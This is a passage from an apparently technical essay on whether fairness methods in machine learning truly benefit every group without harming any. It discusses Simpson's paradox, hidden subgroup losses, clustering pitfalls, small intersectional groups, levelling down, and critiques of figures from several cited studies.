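(800 × 3 − 200 × 10)/1,000 = 0.4.

Researchers who score the whole group can truthfully report a gain. If they scored the 200 people as a separate group, the same model would no longer be a Pareto improvement.

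### Why merging groups is safe and splitting them isn't

Let group G consist of subgroups that don't overlap, and let w_s be subgroup s's share of G's members. G's average is the weighted average of its subgroups' averages, so

change for G = Σ_s w_s × (change for s).

If no subgroup lost, no term in the sum is negative, so G didn't lose either. If some subgroup also gained, G gained. A Pareto improvement across subgroups is therefore still a Pareto improvement however researchers merge them. But a Pareto improvement across merged groups can hide a subgroup's loss, as in the group of 1,000.

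The proof requires each subgroup to have the same share under both models. Suppose the old model scores 90 for experienced users and 60 for beginners, and the new one scores 92 and 62. If half of the old model's test users are experienced but only 30% of the new model's are, the overall average falls from 75 to 71 although both subgroups gained 2 points. If 70% of the new model's users are experienced, both subgroups could lose 2 points and the average would still rise to 79. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, can affect any comparison that tests two models on different people or at different times. Dropping ties from a win rate can also cause it, because different prompts drop out for each model.

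The score must also be an average over people. AUC, which Zong and colleagues used for medical images, isn't such an average, because it also compares sick patients in one subgroup with healthy patients in another. So every subgroup's AUC can rise while the AUC for everyone together falls.

### Medical models that use age, sex and race

Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, looked for hidden losses in medical models that take group attributes as inputs. They set two conditions for the fair use of such attributes. Write R_g(h₀) for group g's error rate under a generic model without the attributes, and R_g(h_g) for its error rate under the personalized model when its members report their group truthfully. The conditions are

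R_g(h_g) ≤ R_g(h₀) for every group g (rationality)

R_g(h_g) ≤ R_g(h_g′) for every pair of groups g and g′ (envy-freeness).

Rationality means that no group does worse than it would under the generic model, which is the "no harm" part of a Pareto improvement. Envy-freeness means that no group would get better predictions by claiming to be another group. A model that predicted deaths among patients with acute kidney injury failed this second condition, because men whose race was recorded as "other" would have had an error rate 5.6 points lower if they had reported any other race.

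Suriyakumar and colleagues trained a model to screen 1,152 people for sleep apnea. Adding age and sex lowered the overall error rate on the training data from 20.4% to 19.4%, but raised the error rate for two of the six groups.

| Group | People | Generic error | Personalized error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% |
| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% |
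| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% |

Merging the rows hides both losses. When people are grouped by sex alone, the error rate falls by about 1.2 points for women and 0.7 for men. When they are grouped by age alone, it falls by 4.2 points for people under 30 and by about 0.6 points in each older band. The personalized model is a Pareto improvement across sexes and across age bands, but not across combinations of the two.

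The losses are small, at about three extra errors among older women and one among younger men. The overall improvement may not be reliable either. In the main results, which use test data, the same type of model had an overall error rate 1 point higher than the generic model's.

A simpler invented case from the same paper shows how such harm arises. Young men and old women all have a condition, and young women and old men don't. The generic model predicts that nobody has it, and makes 50 errors among 101 people. The usual way to add age and sex to a simple model is with one fixed adjustment for being young and another for being female, so the model can't represent young women's low risk. The best such model gets the young men and old women right but all 24 young women wrong. Women and young people each gain one correct prediction overall, yet every young woman's prediction changes from right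 to wrong.

Suriyakumar and colleagues tested six clinical datasets. With the standard type of model, at least one group had a statistically significant violation in error rates on four datasets, and in AUC or calibration on five. These counts are approximate, partly because the paper's table lists error-rate violations on five datasets, not four. The tests also used a 10% significance level, so without a correction for the number of groups, chance alone could produce a violation on two or more datasets. Changing how the model encoded the groups sometimes only moved the harm from one group to another. On one dataset, it removed a violation for older men and created one for older women.

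### Declared, learned and simulated groups

Researchers can group people by self-declared characteristics, such as age or nationality. They can define these groups before seeing any results, and other people can check them. Such groups are the natural choice for a claim that a model didn't harm women or speakers of a particular language. Wu and Bodhwani consider declared attributes most defensible for defining and auditing a population, and warn against assuming that everyone in a group shares one viewpoint.

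Averages for declared groups can also hide important disagreements within those groups. *HumT DumT* (2025) examines how human-like a tone people prefer in a chatbot's answers. In PRISM, a dataset that links people's ratings of answers to their backgrounds, this preference didn't differ significantly by race, gender, age or familiarity with language models. A change in tone could therefore please some users and annoy others while every demographic group's average stayed about the same.

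Clustering people by their choices can reveal these divisions, but a cluster that predicts choices well may not correspond to any stable community. Wu and Bodhwani suggest checking that the clusters persist under resampling, predict answers to new questions, and add information beyond simple descriptors. The clusters also depend on the analyst's decisions. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) adapts the clustering procedure from MaxMin-RLHF, and the analyst has to supply both the number of clusters and a way of choosing the starting point.

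A bigger problem occurs when the method under test creates the clusters used to evaluate it. *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses much the same procedure to divide users between two copies of a dialogue model. Which copy fits a user better then determines whether that user counts as "majority" or "minority".

Grouping users by which model best fits their choices, then scoring the models on those same choices, can show a gain where none exists. Suppose every user chooses between friendly and formal answers by tossing a coin, ten times each. A single reward model predicts 50% of the choices. Suppose we instead use two reward models, one that always predicts "friendly" and one that always predicts "formal", and assign each user to whichever fits better. A user who picked the friendly answer seven times goes to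 the friendly model, which is right 70% of the time. Averaged over all users, accuracy is about 62%. Both groups seem to gain 12 points, though no user has a preference to learn. On new choices by the same users, accuracy would return to 50%.

Statisticians call this double dipping. *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) illustrates it with observations from a single bell curve. A clustering algorithm splits the observations into two groups, and an ordinary test then finds a significant difference between them. Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, point out that defining the clusters on one dataset and testing them on another doesn't solve the problem, because researchers still have to use the second dataset to decide which cluster each of its members belongs to. Gao and colleagues instead calculate how large a difference chance would produce,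 considering only datasets that would have led to the same clusters. *Selective Inference for Deep Clustering in Latent Spaces* (2026) extends this approach to clusters found in a neural network's internal features.

Preference data allows an easier remedy because each user makes many choices. Researchers can use some of each user's choices to assign them to a cluster, then score the models on the rest. This removes the false gain in the coin-tossing example, but the clusters still follow divisions that the new method can represent. Someone who likes jokes in casual conversation but not in medical advice may be badly served by both the "friendly" and the "formal" model, and their cluster's average would hide that loss. Researchers should therefore also report results for groups defined independently of the method.

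Simulated users avoid this problem because their group membership is known. Researchers can also give the groups directly opposed tastes and vary their sizes, but Wu and Bodhwani note that inventing many personas doesn't show how common any of them are among real people.

Simulated groups can also be too uniform. *Large language models that replace human participants* (2024) compares four language models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities, and concludes that the models misportray groups and understate the differences within them. If all the members of a group want the same thing, as MaxMin-RLHF's simulated users did, a gain for the group is a gain for every member, so dividing the group more finely can't reveal losers like the 200 people in the opening example. Basing each persona on a real person's earlier survey answers may help, but *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate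 Human Survey Findings?* (2026) recommends treating such personas as instruments that work under certain conditions, not as replacements for human data.

### One dataset, seven sets of groups

Even with declared characteristics, researchers have to decide which ones to use and where to draw the lines. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, examined how 142 publications made these decisions. Nine of them used Bank, a dataset of calls in which a Portuguese bank tried to sell savings deposits. The nine had made seven different combinations of three choices:

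- which of two versions of the dataset to use;
- whether to compare groups by age, job or marital status;
- how to divide age into two groups, for which there were three rules.

One of the age rules separated people aged 25 to 59 from everyone else. This put students and pensioners in the same group, where a loss for one could cancel a gain for the other.

Simson and colleagues trained the same 13 types of model under each of the seven combinations, and ranked them by predictive performance and by equalized odds. Performance rankings were fairly stable, with an average correlation of 0.747 between combinations. For equalized odds, the average correlation was 0.04, so a model's rank under one combination was almost no use for predicting its rank under another. In one comparison, the second-fairest model became the second-least fair.

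The rankings could also differ for reasons other than arbitrary coding. A model that treats age groups equally won't necessarily treat married and single people equally, so some rankings should differ. Noise could also have lowered the correlation. To measure its effect, researchers would need to repeat the experiment with the same coding and check how well the rankings agree. Still, a paper that reports "fairness on Bank" without describing its groups leaves out a choice that could reverse the result.

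Sometimes researchers remove a group altogether. Simson and colleagues could reconstruct how 59 publications had handled race in COMPAS, a dataset of risk scores for criminal defendants, and found eight approaches. Thirty-eight publications discarded some racial groups, 20 merged them, and one kept all six. Fifty-three were left with only two groups. If a study that discarded groups finds that no group lost, that finding doesn't apply to the discarded defendants. Only the publication that kept all six groups had separate categories for Asian and Native American defendants.

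Some papers compare groups that can't be identified from the data. Ten of 22 publications that used the German Credit dataset reported extracting people's sex or gender from a column that doesn't contain enough information to determine it.

### Choosing the beneficiary by head count

Some fairness methods require the user to specify which group to help. In *Fairness Theatre* (2026), McConvey, Zhai and colleagues tested six methods on a model that predicts whether students at an Ontario college will finish their programs. They built the model from 168,550 student records to imitate a commercial system whose workings the college couldn't see. Advisors contact the students predicted to fail.

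One method changes predictions in favor of an "unprivileged" group. McConvey and colleagues' version chose the smallest group, international students, even though the model already predicted success for 91.6% of them, compared with 75.6% of domestic students. The method changed 706 predictions, all for international students, and raised their predicted success rate to 95.6%. Repeating the procedure with 20 random seeds gave the same result, because the rule for choosing the group depends only on group size.

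If a prediction of success counts as a benefit, this is a Pareto improvement, because one group gained and the other stayed the same. But a struggling student whom the model expects to succeed gets no call from an advisor. The method chose the wrong group to benefit, international students, and made them worse off. The share of unsuccessful international students whom the model missed rose from 56.3% to 77.3%. The reported rates imply that roughly 570 of the 706 changed predictions went from correct to wrong, and that accuracy for international students fell by about 2.5 points.

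McConvey and colleagues reran the experiment with a new rule that favored the group with the lowest predicted success rate. The method then changed no predictions, because other parts of their version also assumed that the group to help would be a minority. Another method had made the same mistake under the head-count rule. With the new rule, it reduced the gap in predicted success from 16.1 points to 8.6, but it also missed more struggling domestic students (49.9% instead of 43.8%). The choice of rule made no difference for age or gender, where the smallest group also had the lowest predicted success rate. McConvey and colleagues don't consider either rule a proper definition of disadvantage, which requires knowledge of the students' circumstances.

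### Finer groups contain fewer people

The sleep apnea example suggests dividing people by several characteristics at once, but the number of groups multiplies with each added characteristic. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities or localities, which makes 2³ × 3 × 9 × 12 = 2,592 groups. A test set of 100,000 people would contain about 39 per group if the groups were equal in size. At 80% accuracy, each group's score would have a standard error of more than 6 percentage points.

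In the Ontario study, for example, the "unknown gender" category combined non-binary students, students who declined to answer and students with missing records, but still had only 42 students in the test data. The model correctly identified 66.7% of the successful students in this group. Three methods raised that share to 72.2%, and a fourth raised it to 100%. The reported rates fit a total of 18 successful students, so the rise to 72.2% came from correctly identifying one more student.

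One response is to accept less certainty for smaller groups. A 2018 method by Kearns and colleagues multiplies each group's disparity by its share of the population before comparing it with a limit. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard for the people most in need of protection. With a limit of 0.01, a group under 1% of the population would pass even if the model were wrong about every member. Collecting more data on a group can also turn a pass into a failure. A 70-percentage-point disparity counts as 0.007 when the group makes up 1% of the data, but as 0.14 when it makes up 20%.

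Another response is partial pooling, which adjusts a small group's estimate toward those of similar groups. Wu and Bodhwani say this can stabilize estimates if researchers state their assumptions. Assuming that similar groups have similar results is risky for a Pareto claim, because if one small group lost while similar groups gained, pooling would pull its estimate toward a gain.

Himmelreich and colleagues propose two fairness metrics that hold every group to the same standard and take uncertainty into account. For each group, they calculate

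accuracy ± 1.64 × √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy)/n),

where n is the number of people in the group. The "optimist's" metric is the lowest upper limit of any group, the highest standard that the data don't rule out. The "pessimist's" metric is the lowest lower limit, the standard that the data support for every group. If a group's measured accuracy is 70%, its limits are 55% and 85% with 25 people, and 67.6% and 72.4% with 1,000.

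The two tests fail in different ways when groups are small. Suppose a group of 50 must reach 70% accuracy. If its true accuracy is only 60%, the optimist's test detects the shortfall about 44% of the time. If its true accuracy is 80%, the pessimist's test confirms that it meets the standard about 58% of the time. Researchers could adapt either test to a Pareto claim by replacing accuracy with the change from the baseline. The pessimist's version would then test every group for non-inferiority, while the optimist's version would only check for significant losses.

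The formula also fails for very small groups. If a group has one member, both limits are 100% when the model is right about that person and 0% when it is wrong. In the second case, this one prediction sets the score for the whole model. An exact binomial calculation would avoid this false certainty. For one correct prediction, it gives a lower limit of 5%.

### Searching for groups that lost

Instead of measuring every combination, researchers can search for the groups in which a model's errors differ most. Debelak (2026), in *FairTree*, adapts a method that psychologists use to find test questions that are unfair to some test takers. To check whether a model's errors depend on age, for example, FairTree's main version works as follows:

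1. Sort the n test cases by age.
2. Calculate each case's error R_i (the prediction minus the true value) and subtract the average error.
3. Add up the results from the youngest person to the oldest, and divide each running total by σ√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the errors.
4. Find the largest absolute value. If errors don't depend on age, it exceeds 1.358 only about 5% of the time.
5. If it does exceed the cutoff, split the cases at that age and repeat the search within each part.

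A second test checks for groups whose errors vary more, and FairTree corrects for testing several characteristics. When a characteristic's categories have no natural order, as with occupation, it uses half of the data to order them and the other half for the test, so that the ordering does not bias the result.

Debelak tested FairTree on simulated essay scores. The table shows how often each method detected a 0.25-point difference in a sample of 500, where individual errors had a standard deviation of 0.5. The permutation version of FairTree reshuffles group membership instead of using running totals. SliceLine is an earlier search tool.

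| People in the smaller group | FairTree, running totals | FairTree, permutation | SliceLine, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 31.5% | 19.2% | 5.2% |
| 100 | 90.8% | 28.2% | 3.1% |
| 150 | 99.1% | 37.0% | 8.9% |
| 250 | 99.9% | 34.2% | 36.2% |

When no difference existed, the running-totals version raised a false alarm in at most 4.6% of simulations. SliceLine detected nothing with its default settings, but after tuning it raised a false alarm in 94% of simulations with 100 cases and 26% with 500.

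FairTree was less reliable when characteristics were related. In one simulation, the model penalized essays on one topic, and boys and girls tended to choose different topics. The running-totals version always detected a problem but correctly identified its source only 66% of the time. A researcher might conclude that girls had lost when the loss actually fell on people who wrote about that topic.

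Because FairTree examines one characteristic at a time, it can also miss losses that appear only in combinations. Suppose that, among four equal-sized groups, younger women and older men each gain 5 points, while older women and younger men each lose 3. Women, men, younger people and older people all gain 1 point on average. Neither age nor sex shows a difference, so FairTree has no basis for a first split, even though half of the population has lost. FairTree did find a combined effect in all of Debelak's simulations of a penalty for boys on one topic, but in those simulations boys overall and the topic overall also scored lower.

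FairTree examines a single model, so to check a claimed Pareto improvement, researchers would have to give it the difference between the two models' errors on each case. Debelak notes that Chouldechova and G'Sell had already designed a similar search for comparing two classifiers. A difference between groups doesn't prove that one of them lost, because one may have gained more than the other. The search also exaggerates the difference, because it picks the split where the difference looks largest. Researchers can search half of the data for groups that may be worse off and run a non-inferiority test on those groups in the other half, but this leaves even fewer people in the small groups.

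## When one group can gain without another losing

Even a perfect evaluation can find a Pareto improvement only if one is available. Suppose we plot every model that developers could get from the same data, inputs and model type, with group A's accuracy on the horizontal axis and group B's on the vertical axis. The Pareto frontier is the upper-right edge of this cloud of points. A Pareto improvement moves a model up, right or both, and never down or left. A model inside the cloud can be improved this way, but once it is on the frontier, any change that helps one group hurts the other.

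So a real gain occurs either because the baseline was below the frontier or because developers moved the frontier. They can move it by collecting more data, using a larger model, adding inputs or training a separate model for each group. Sharing reward features between groups, as SharedRep-RLHF does, has a similar effect to collecting more data.

Empirical risk minimization (ERM) produces a model on the frontier for training error, but if that model has memorized its training examples, it can be far from the frontier for people outside the training data.

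### An example with shared and conflicting tastes

Suppose a language model answers 100 prompts for two groups. On 60 of them, both groups prefer the same answer, such as code that works. On the other 40, group A wants a brief answer and group B wants a detailed one. The model can't tell who is asking. Let q be the share of the 60 shared prompts on which it gives the preferred answer, and t the share of the other 40 on which it is brief. The number of prompts on which each group gets the answer it prefers is

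A = 60q + 40t

B = 60q + 40(1 − t).

| Model | q | t | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.8 | 0.75 | 78 | 58 |
| Less often brief | 0.8 | 0.50 | 68 | 68 |
| Better on shared prompts | 1.0 | 0.75 | 90 | 70 |
| Both changes | 1.0 | 0.50 | 80 | 80 |
| Both groups identified | 1.0 | n/a | 100 | 100 |

The two scores add up to 120q + 40 regardless of t, so changing t takes as many points from one group as it gives to the other. The baseline's total is 136 and the highest possible total is 160, so group B can gain at most 24 points before group A starts to lose. Once q reaches 1, the model is on the frontier, and neither group can gain without the other losing. Telling the model which group a user belongs to moves the frontier, because the model can then be brief with one group and detailed with the other.

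When developers make both changes, group A gains 12 points on the shared prompts and loses 10 on the others, for an overall gain of only 2. If researchers tested only the prompts on which the groups disagree, they would find a loss for group A and miss the Pareto improvement.

### Fairness methods that made both groups worse off

Many fairness methods move models in the opposite direction, down and to the left. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus et al., 2022) tested seven existing methods on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The classifiers predicted attributes such as "smiling" or "wearing hat", and the two groups were people labeled male and everyone else. The table compares each method with a similar model that had no fairness technique. The figures are averages over 13 attributes, and the last column shows the gap between the groups' true positive rates.

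| Method | Better-off group's accuracy | Worse-off group's accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting | 93.66 → 93.35 | 89.52 → 89.06 | 15.20 → 7.67 |
| Domain-discriminative | 93.66 → 93.69 | 89.52 → 89.39 | 15.20 → 15.08 |
| Domain-independent | 93.66 → 93.04 | 89.52 → 88.93 | 15.20 → 9.56 |
| Adversarial | 93.66 → 93.15 | 89.52 → 88.08 | 15.20 → 18.87 |
| Synthetic images | 94.46 → 94.03 | 90.14 → 89.85 | 12.54 → 9.11 |
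| Fairness penalty | 94.46 → 94.42 | 90.14 → 87.86 | 12.54 → 3.77 |
| FairMixup | 93.85 → 90.42 | 91.44 → 86.36 | 7.97 → 3.58 |

Six of the seven methods narrowed the gap, but all seven lowered accuracy for the worse-off group, and six lowered it for the better-off group too. Some losses are only a few tenths of a point, and Zietlow and colleagues give no standard errors for them, but others are harder to dismiss. The fairness penalty, for example, cut the gap by more than two thirds, but it did so by lowering the true positive rate from 73.88% to 56.11% for the better-off group and from 61.34% to 52.34% for the worse-off group.

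Whether both groups gain can also depend on the metric. The domain-independent method raised both groups' true positive rates but lowered both groups' accuracy, which can happen when a model predicts the positive class more often.

### Why penalties fail on large image models

Zietlow and colleagues explain the losses by splitting each group's error into three parts. Noise (N) comes from labels that the inputs don't fully determine. Bias (B) comes from patterns that the model can't fit. Variance (V) is the extra error that arises because the model learned from one particular sample and must now handle new cases. The gap between two groups' errors is then

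gap = |(N₁ + B₁ + V₁) − (N₂ + B₂ + V₂)|.

A simple model makes many errors on its training data, mostly because of noise and bias. Penalizing the difference between the groups' training errors can therefore shift errors from one group to the other, and the shift usually carries over to new data.

A large image model can fit its training data almost perfectly. Bias is then close to zero, and so is measured noise, because most image datasets treat a single recorded label as the truth. What remains is

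gap ≈ |V₁ − V₂|.

Both groups' training errors are near zero, and so nearly equal, which leaves the penalty little to correct. But a model that guesses at random, or gives everyone the same answer, also has equal true positive rates, so anything that makes the model worse can narrow the gap. Zietlow and colleagues suggest that penalties may make the model worse by adding noise to training, but don't test this directly.

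Simple models aren't safe from the problem either, as the penalized classifiers that Tanji and colleagues trained showed.

### Synthetic photographs that helped

If variance causes the gap, more varied training data should help. Zietlow and colleagues created such data with g-SMOTE, which uses an image generator that can turn a photograph into a list of numbers and back. The method takes a photograph and several similar ones that share the attribute being predicted, picks a random point between their lists, and turns that point into a new image with the same label. An adaptive version regularly uses held-out data to check which group the classifier performs worst on, then adds images of that group.

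Plain g-SMOTE raised accuracy from 94.46% to 94.59% for the better-off group and from 90.14% to 90.35% for the worse-off group. The adaptive version raised the worse-off group to 90.36% but left the better-off group 0.02 points lower. In a separate experiment with 10,000 training images and three runs per attribute, adaptive g-SMOTE raised the worse-off group's accuracy on 28 of 32 attributes and lowered it on two. The average gain was about 0.25 points, but the direction is hard to attribute to chance, even though the attributes come from the same photographs.

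The baseline was reasonably strong because it already used RandAugment, the method that did best in NH-Fair. Without any augmentation, the worse-off group's accuracy was 89.15%. Adaptive g-SMOTE alone raised it to 89.63%, RandAugment alone to 90.17%, and the two together to 90.33%. Most of the gain therefore came from RandAugment's ordinary changes to the images.

Zietlow and colleagues report each model at the point in training where it scored best on the evaluation data, so all the scores are somewhat too high. g-SMOTE is a Pareto improvement only in accuracy, because the worse-off group's true positive rate fell from 61.34% to 58.32% with the plain version and to 59.78% with the adaptive one.

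The trade-off returned when Zietlow and colleagues defined four groups by combining gender with the correct answer, such as men who are smiling and men who aren't. With 160,000 training images, the adaptive version raised the worst group's accuracy from 61.74% to 68.06%, but overall accuracy fell from 87.37% to 85.77%, so at least one group must have lost accuracy. Groups like these conflict almost by definition, because answering "smiling" more often raises accuracy for people who are smiling and lowers it for people who aren't.

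### The objection to levelling down

Suppose a screening model finds 90% of cancers in one group and 80% in another, and a new version finds 78% in both. The new version closes the gap, but doctors will miss more cancers in both groups. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, examine whether losses like these can ever be justified.

If equality is valuable in itself, the new version must be better in at least one respect. The philosopher Derek Parfit, who named the levelling-down objection, asked how a change could be better in any respect if it is better for nobody. Mittelstadt and colleagues add that levelling down can damage people's relationships and standing, through stigma, lost solidarity and unequal concern.

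Defenders of equality for its own sake can reject the assumption behind Parfit's question. Larry Temkin, another philosopher, points out that many people think it bad for the wicked to live better lives than the good, even if changing this would benefit nobody. If justice can matter in this impersonal way, perhaps equality can too. Most of these defenders are pluralists, who think equality is one value among several. They can say the 78% model is better in one respect, because a patient's chance of a missed cancer no longer depends on group, and still say that nobody should use it.

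I think this reply defends the principle but does little to justify any particular model. A pluralist has to weigh the gain in equality against what each group loses. Giving up a tenth of a point to close a 10-point gap is very different from giving up 12 points to close the same gap. Many papers report only overall accuracy and the gap, which isn't enough to distinguish these cases. Mittelstadt and colleagues similarly conclude that the field doesn't do the measurement and reporting needed to justify levelling down.

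Whether one group can gain without another losing also depends on whether people are competing. If an employer has a fixed number of interviews to offer, fewer for one group means more for another. But missing cancers in one group doesn't help anyone in the other.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose "levelling up" instead, by setting a minimum standard for every group. A hospital could require the model to find at least 85% of cancers in each group. The developers could meet this standard by lowering the threshold for the group where the model finds only 80%, without changing anything for the other group. This is a Pareto improvement in cancers found, but the group with the lowered threshold would also get more false alarms.

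### Separate models for each group

*Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* studied training a separate classifier for each group, which is a direct way to move the frontier. *Fairness without Harm* (Ustun, Liu and Parkes, 2019) uses an invented example to show how much this can help. Two groups have about 600 members each. For every combination of inputs, the usual outcome in group A is unusual in group B, and in each group the usual outcome occurs about two thirds of the time.

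| Model | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| One model, ordinary training | 67% | 33% |
| One model, equal accuracy required | 50% | 50% |
| Separate models | 67% | 67% |

Group A is slightly larger, so ordinary training fits A's pattern. No single model that ignores group membership can raise B's accuracy without lowering A's. Using a separate model for each group doubles B's accuracy without lowering A's.

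Real groups are rarely so different, and splitting the data leaves each model with fewer examples. Ustun and colleagues therefore split only where it seems safe. Their standard is the pair of conditions that Suriyakumar and colleagues later used: no group should do better under the shared model or under another group's model. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train one linear classifier on everybody, without group attributes.
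2. Try splitting people by each attribute, such as age or sex, and train a classifier for each part. Keep the split with the lowest estimated risk of breaking either condition, and repeat within the parts.
3. Test each resulting set of classifiers on held-out data, and discard any set that significantly harms a group.
4. From the sets that remain, choose the one with the lowest error for the worst-off group.

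On five datasets about income, reoffending, sleep apnea and lung cancer, the main version of this procedure produced no significant violations on the test data. The largest gain for any group ranged from 2.2 points on one reoffending dataset to 30.8 points on the sleep apnea dataset. Splitting by every attribute at once with ordinary logistic regression produced five violations.

"No significant violations" is a weaker claim than "no harm", as with any such test. The sleep apnea test set had about 750 people in six groups, or roughly 126 per group if the groups were equal. Suppose the new model corrected nine errors in a group and introduced 16. The group's accuracy would fall by 5.6 points, but the p-value would be about 0.11, so a test at the 10% significance level would not count this as a violation. Ustun and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes no harm by default, and mention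 that researchers could reverse that assumption.

They also prove how much data would guarantee both conditions. With Z groups, H possible classifiers and an advantage of ε on the training data, a group needs at least

n = [64 ln H + 4 ln(2Z²/δ)]/ε²

members for the guarantee to hold with probability 1 − δ. For six groups, 1,000 possible classifiers, a 5-point advantage and 90% confidence, that is about 190,000 people per group. The largest of the five datasets had 62,916 people in total. Much smaller samples may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

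The shared model was already at or near its training frontier, because ordinary training minimized its error directly. The gains therefore had to come from using group membership. But the baseline was a linear model that didn't use the group attributes, and a more flexible shared model that included them might have achieved much of the same gain.

Outside evidence is mixed. *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (2025) reports a test of separate classifiers on images, without Ustun and colleagues' procedure for choosing the splits. The classifiers did well when the groups were balanced, but on HAM10000 they failed to beat ERM for groups defined by either gender or age. The test isn't a replication, because it left out the step designed to prevent harm, but it does show why that step is necessary.

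*Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) extends the idea to data without demographic labels by learning the groups and their classifiers together. It reports better accuracy and fairness than methods that use the labels. But its guarantee covers only the learned groups, so a change that harms none of them could still harm women or older people.

### Pareto-efficient fairness

Balashankar, Lees and colleagues (2019), in *What is Fair?*, kept a single model but changed what it aims for. They first train a model on each group alone to estimate the best accuracy f*_g that the group could have. A group's shortfall under the shared model is then

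ε_g = 1 − f_g/f*_g,

where f_g is its actual accuracy. Training minimizes the usual error plus a penalty on the total shortfall and on how much the shortfall varies between groups. If the shared model does better for a group than f*_g, the procedure raises the target and trains again. Making a group worse raises the total shortfall but can reduce the variation, so the penalty can still reward levelling down if the variation has enough weight.

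They tested the method on Adult, a census dataset for predicting income, with four groups defined by race and gender. It appeared to help all four, but the result depended on the size of the neural network:

| Model | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, three layers | 89.0 | 88.3 | 81.8 | 78.4 |
| New method, three layers | 93.5 | 91.5 | 84.4 | 79.7 |
| Baseline, one layer | 92.9 | 91.4 | 84.9 | 80.9 |
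| New method, one layer | 92.3 | 89.8 | 81.2 | 73.3 |

The new method is a Pareto improvement over the baseline when the network has three layers, but it is worse for every group when the network has one. Balashankar and colleagues suggest that a larger network has more capacity to learn what each group needs. However, the baseline became less accurate for every group when the network grew, so the three-layer baseline clearly fell short of what ordinary training could achieve. The best version of the new method is better than the one-layer baseline for two groups and worse for the other two.

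The overall results for Adult are also hard to believe. The baseline's reported overall accuracy is 63.0%, but its accuracy is at least 78.4% in every group, and an average can't be lower than all of its parts. The reported error rates also imply that the baseline flagged high earners no more often than low earners.

On the other two datasets, the method had lower overall accuracy than ordinary training, with 71.1% against 74.9% for credit risk and 87.9% against 93.9% for heart attacks. It beat two other fairness methods on all three datasets. That fits the paper's theorem, which compares the method with models that must treat groups equally, not with ordinary training. These are the developers' own results, and the inconsistencies would need to be explained before anyone could rely on them.

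### Choosing a point on the frontier

BADR, the method that Tanji and colleagues introduced in 2026, has a different purpose. It searches the frontier for the model that scores best on a fairness measure chosen by the user. If F_g(w) is group g's training error under model w, BADR gives each group a weight λ_g and solves two problems together:

- for any set of weights, find the model w that minimizes Σ λ_g F_g(w);
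- choose the weights whose model has the lowest unfairness.

The weights are positive or zero and add up to 1. For the simple models that Tanji and colleagues study, every solution to the first problem is on the training frontier, so BADR avoids the inefficiency of fairness penalties. For any model below the frontier, some model on it is better for at least one group and no worse for the rest. But BADR picks the fairest model on the frontier, which may be worse for some group than the model below the frontier.

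BADR also cannot produce a Pareto improvement over ERM in training error, since both are on the same frontier. At most, it can lower unfairness by raising one group's error to reduce another's.

Tanji and colleagues compared BADR with four other ways of choosing a point on the frontier, which are better baselines than inefficient penalized models. On 102 census datasets, divided by gender, BADR's average unfairness on test data was 0.295, compared with 0.343 for equal group weights. Average accuracy was 76.28% for BADR and 76.37% for equal weights. Equal weighting should be close to ERM when the numbers of men and women are similar.

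Tanji and colleagues describe this as better fairness without loss of accuracy, because the difference in accuracy is tiny compared with a standard deviation of about 12 points. But that standard deviation reflects variation across datasets, some of which are much harder than others. Comparing the two methods on each dataset would remove most of this variation. A fall of 0.09 points may well be unimportant, but it means at least one group lost accuracy on at least one dataset. They don't report test accuracy for each group, and they leave open how well gains on the training frontier carry over to new data, so an independent test could start with those two questions.

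### Marks of a real gain

Gains are most convincing when researchers can find their cause before applying the method. The CelebA classifiers fitted their training photographs almost perfectly but made errors on new ones, so extra images could reduce variance. In Ustun and colleagues' example, the shared model misclassified most of group B, while a model trained on B alone classified most of it correctly.

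If the explanation is correct, the gain should also shrink when something else removes the cause. Adaptive g-SMOTE added 0.48 points for the worse-off group without other augmentation, but only 0.16 on top of RandAugment. The gain from Pareto-efficient fairness disappeared when the baseline used a smaller network, which suggests that the gain came from a poor baseline rather than from resolving a conflict between groups.

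To estimate how much each group could gain, researchers can tune a separate model for each one and compare it with the shared baseline. If the baseline already matches every separate model, a better model of the same type is unlikely to help any group. Otherwise, each group's shortfall is a rough estimate of its possible gain, although one shared model may be unable to achieve all of those gains at once. The estimate is least reliable for small groups, whose separate models may perform badly only because they have too little data.

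In the example with 100 prompts, a Pareto improvement by a model that can't identify its users has to come from the 60 prompts on which the groups agree. If both groups seemed to gain on the other 40, where each group prefers the answer the other rejects, the evaluation would probably contain an error.
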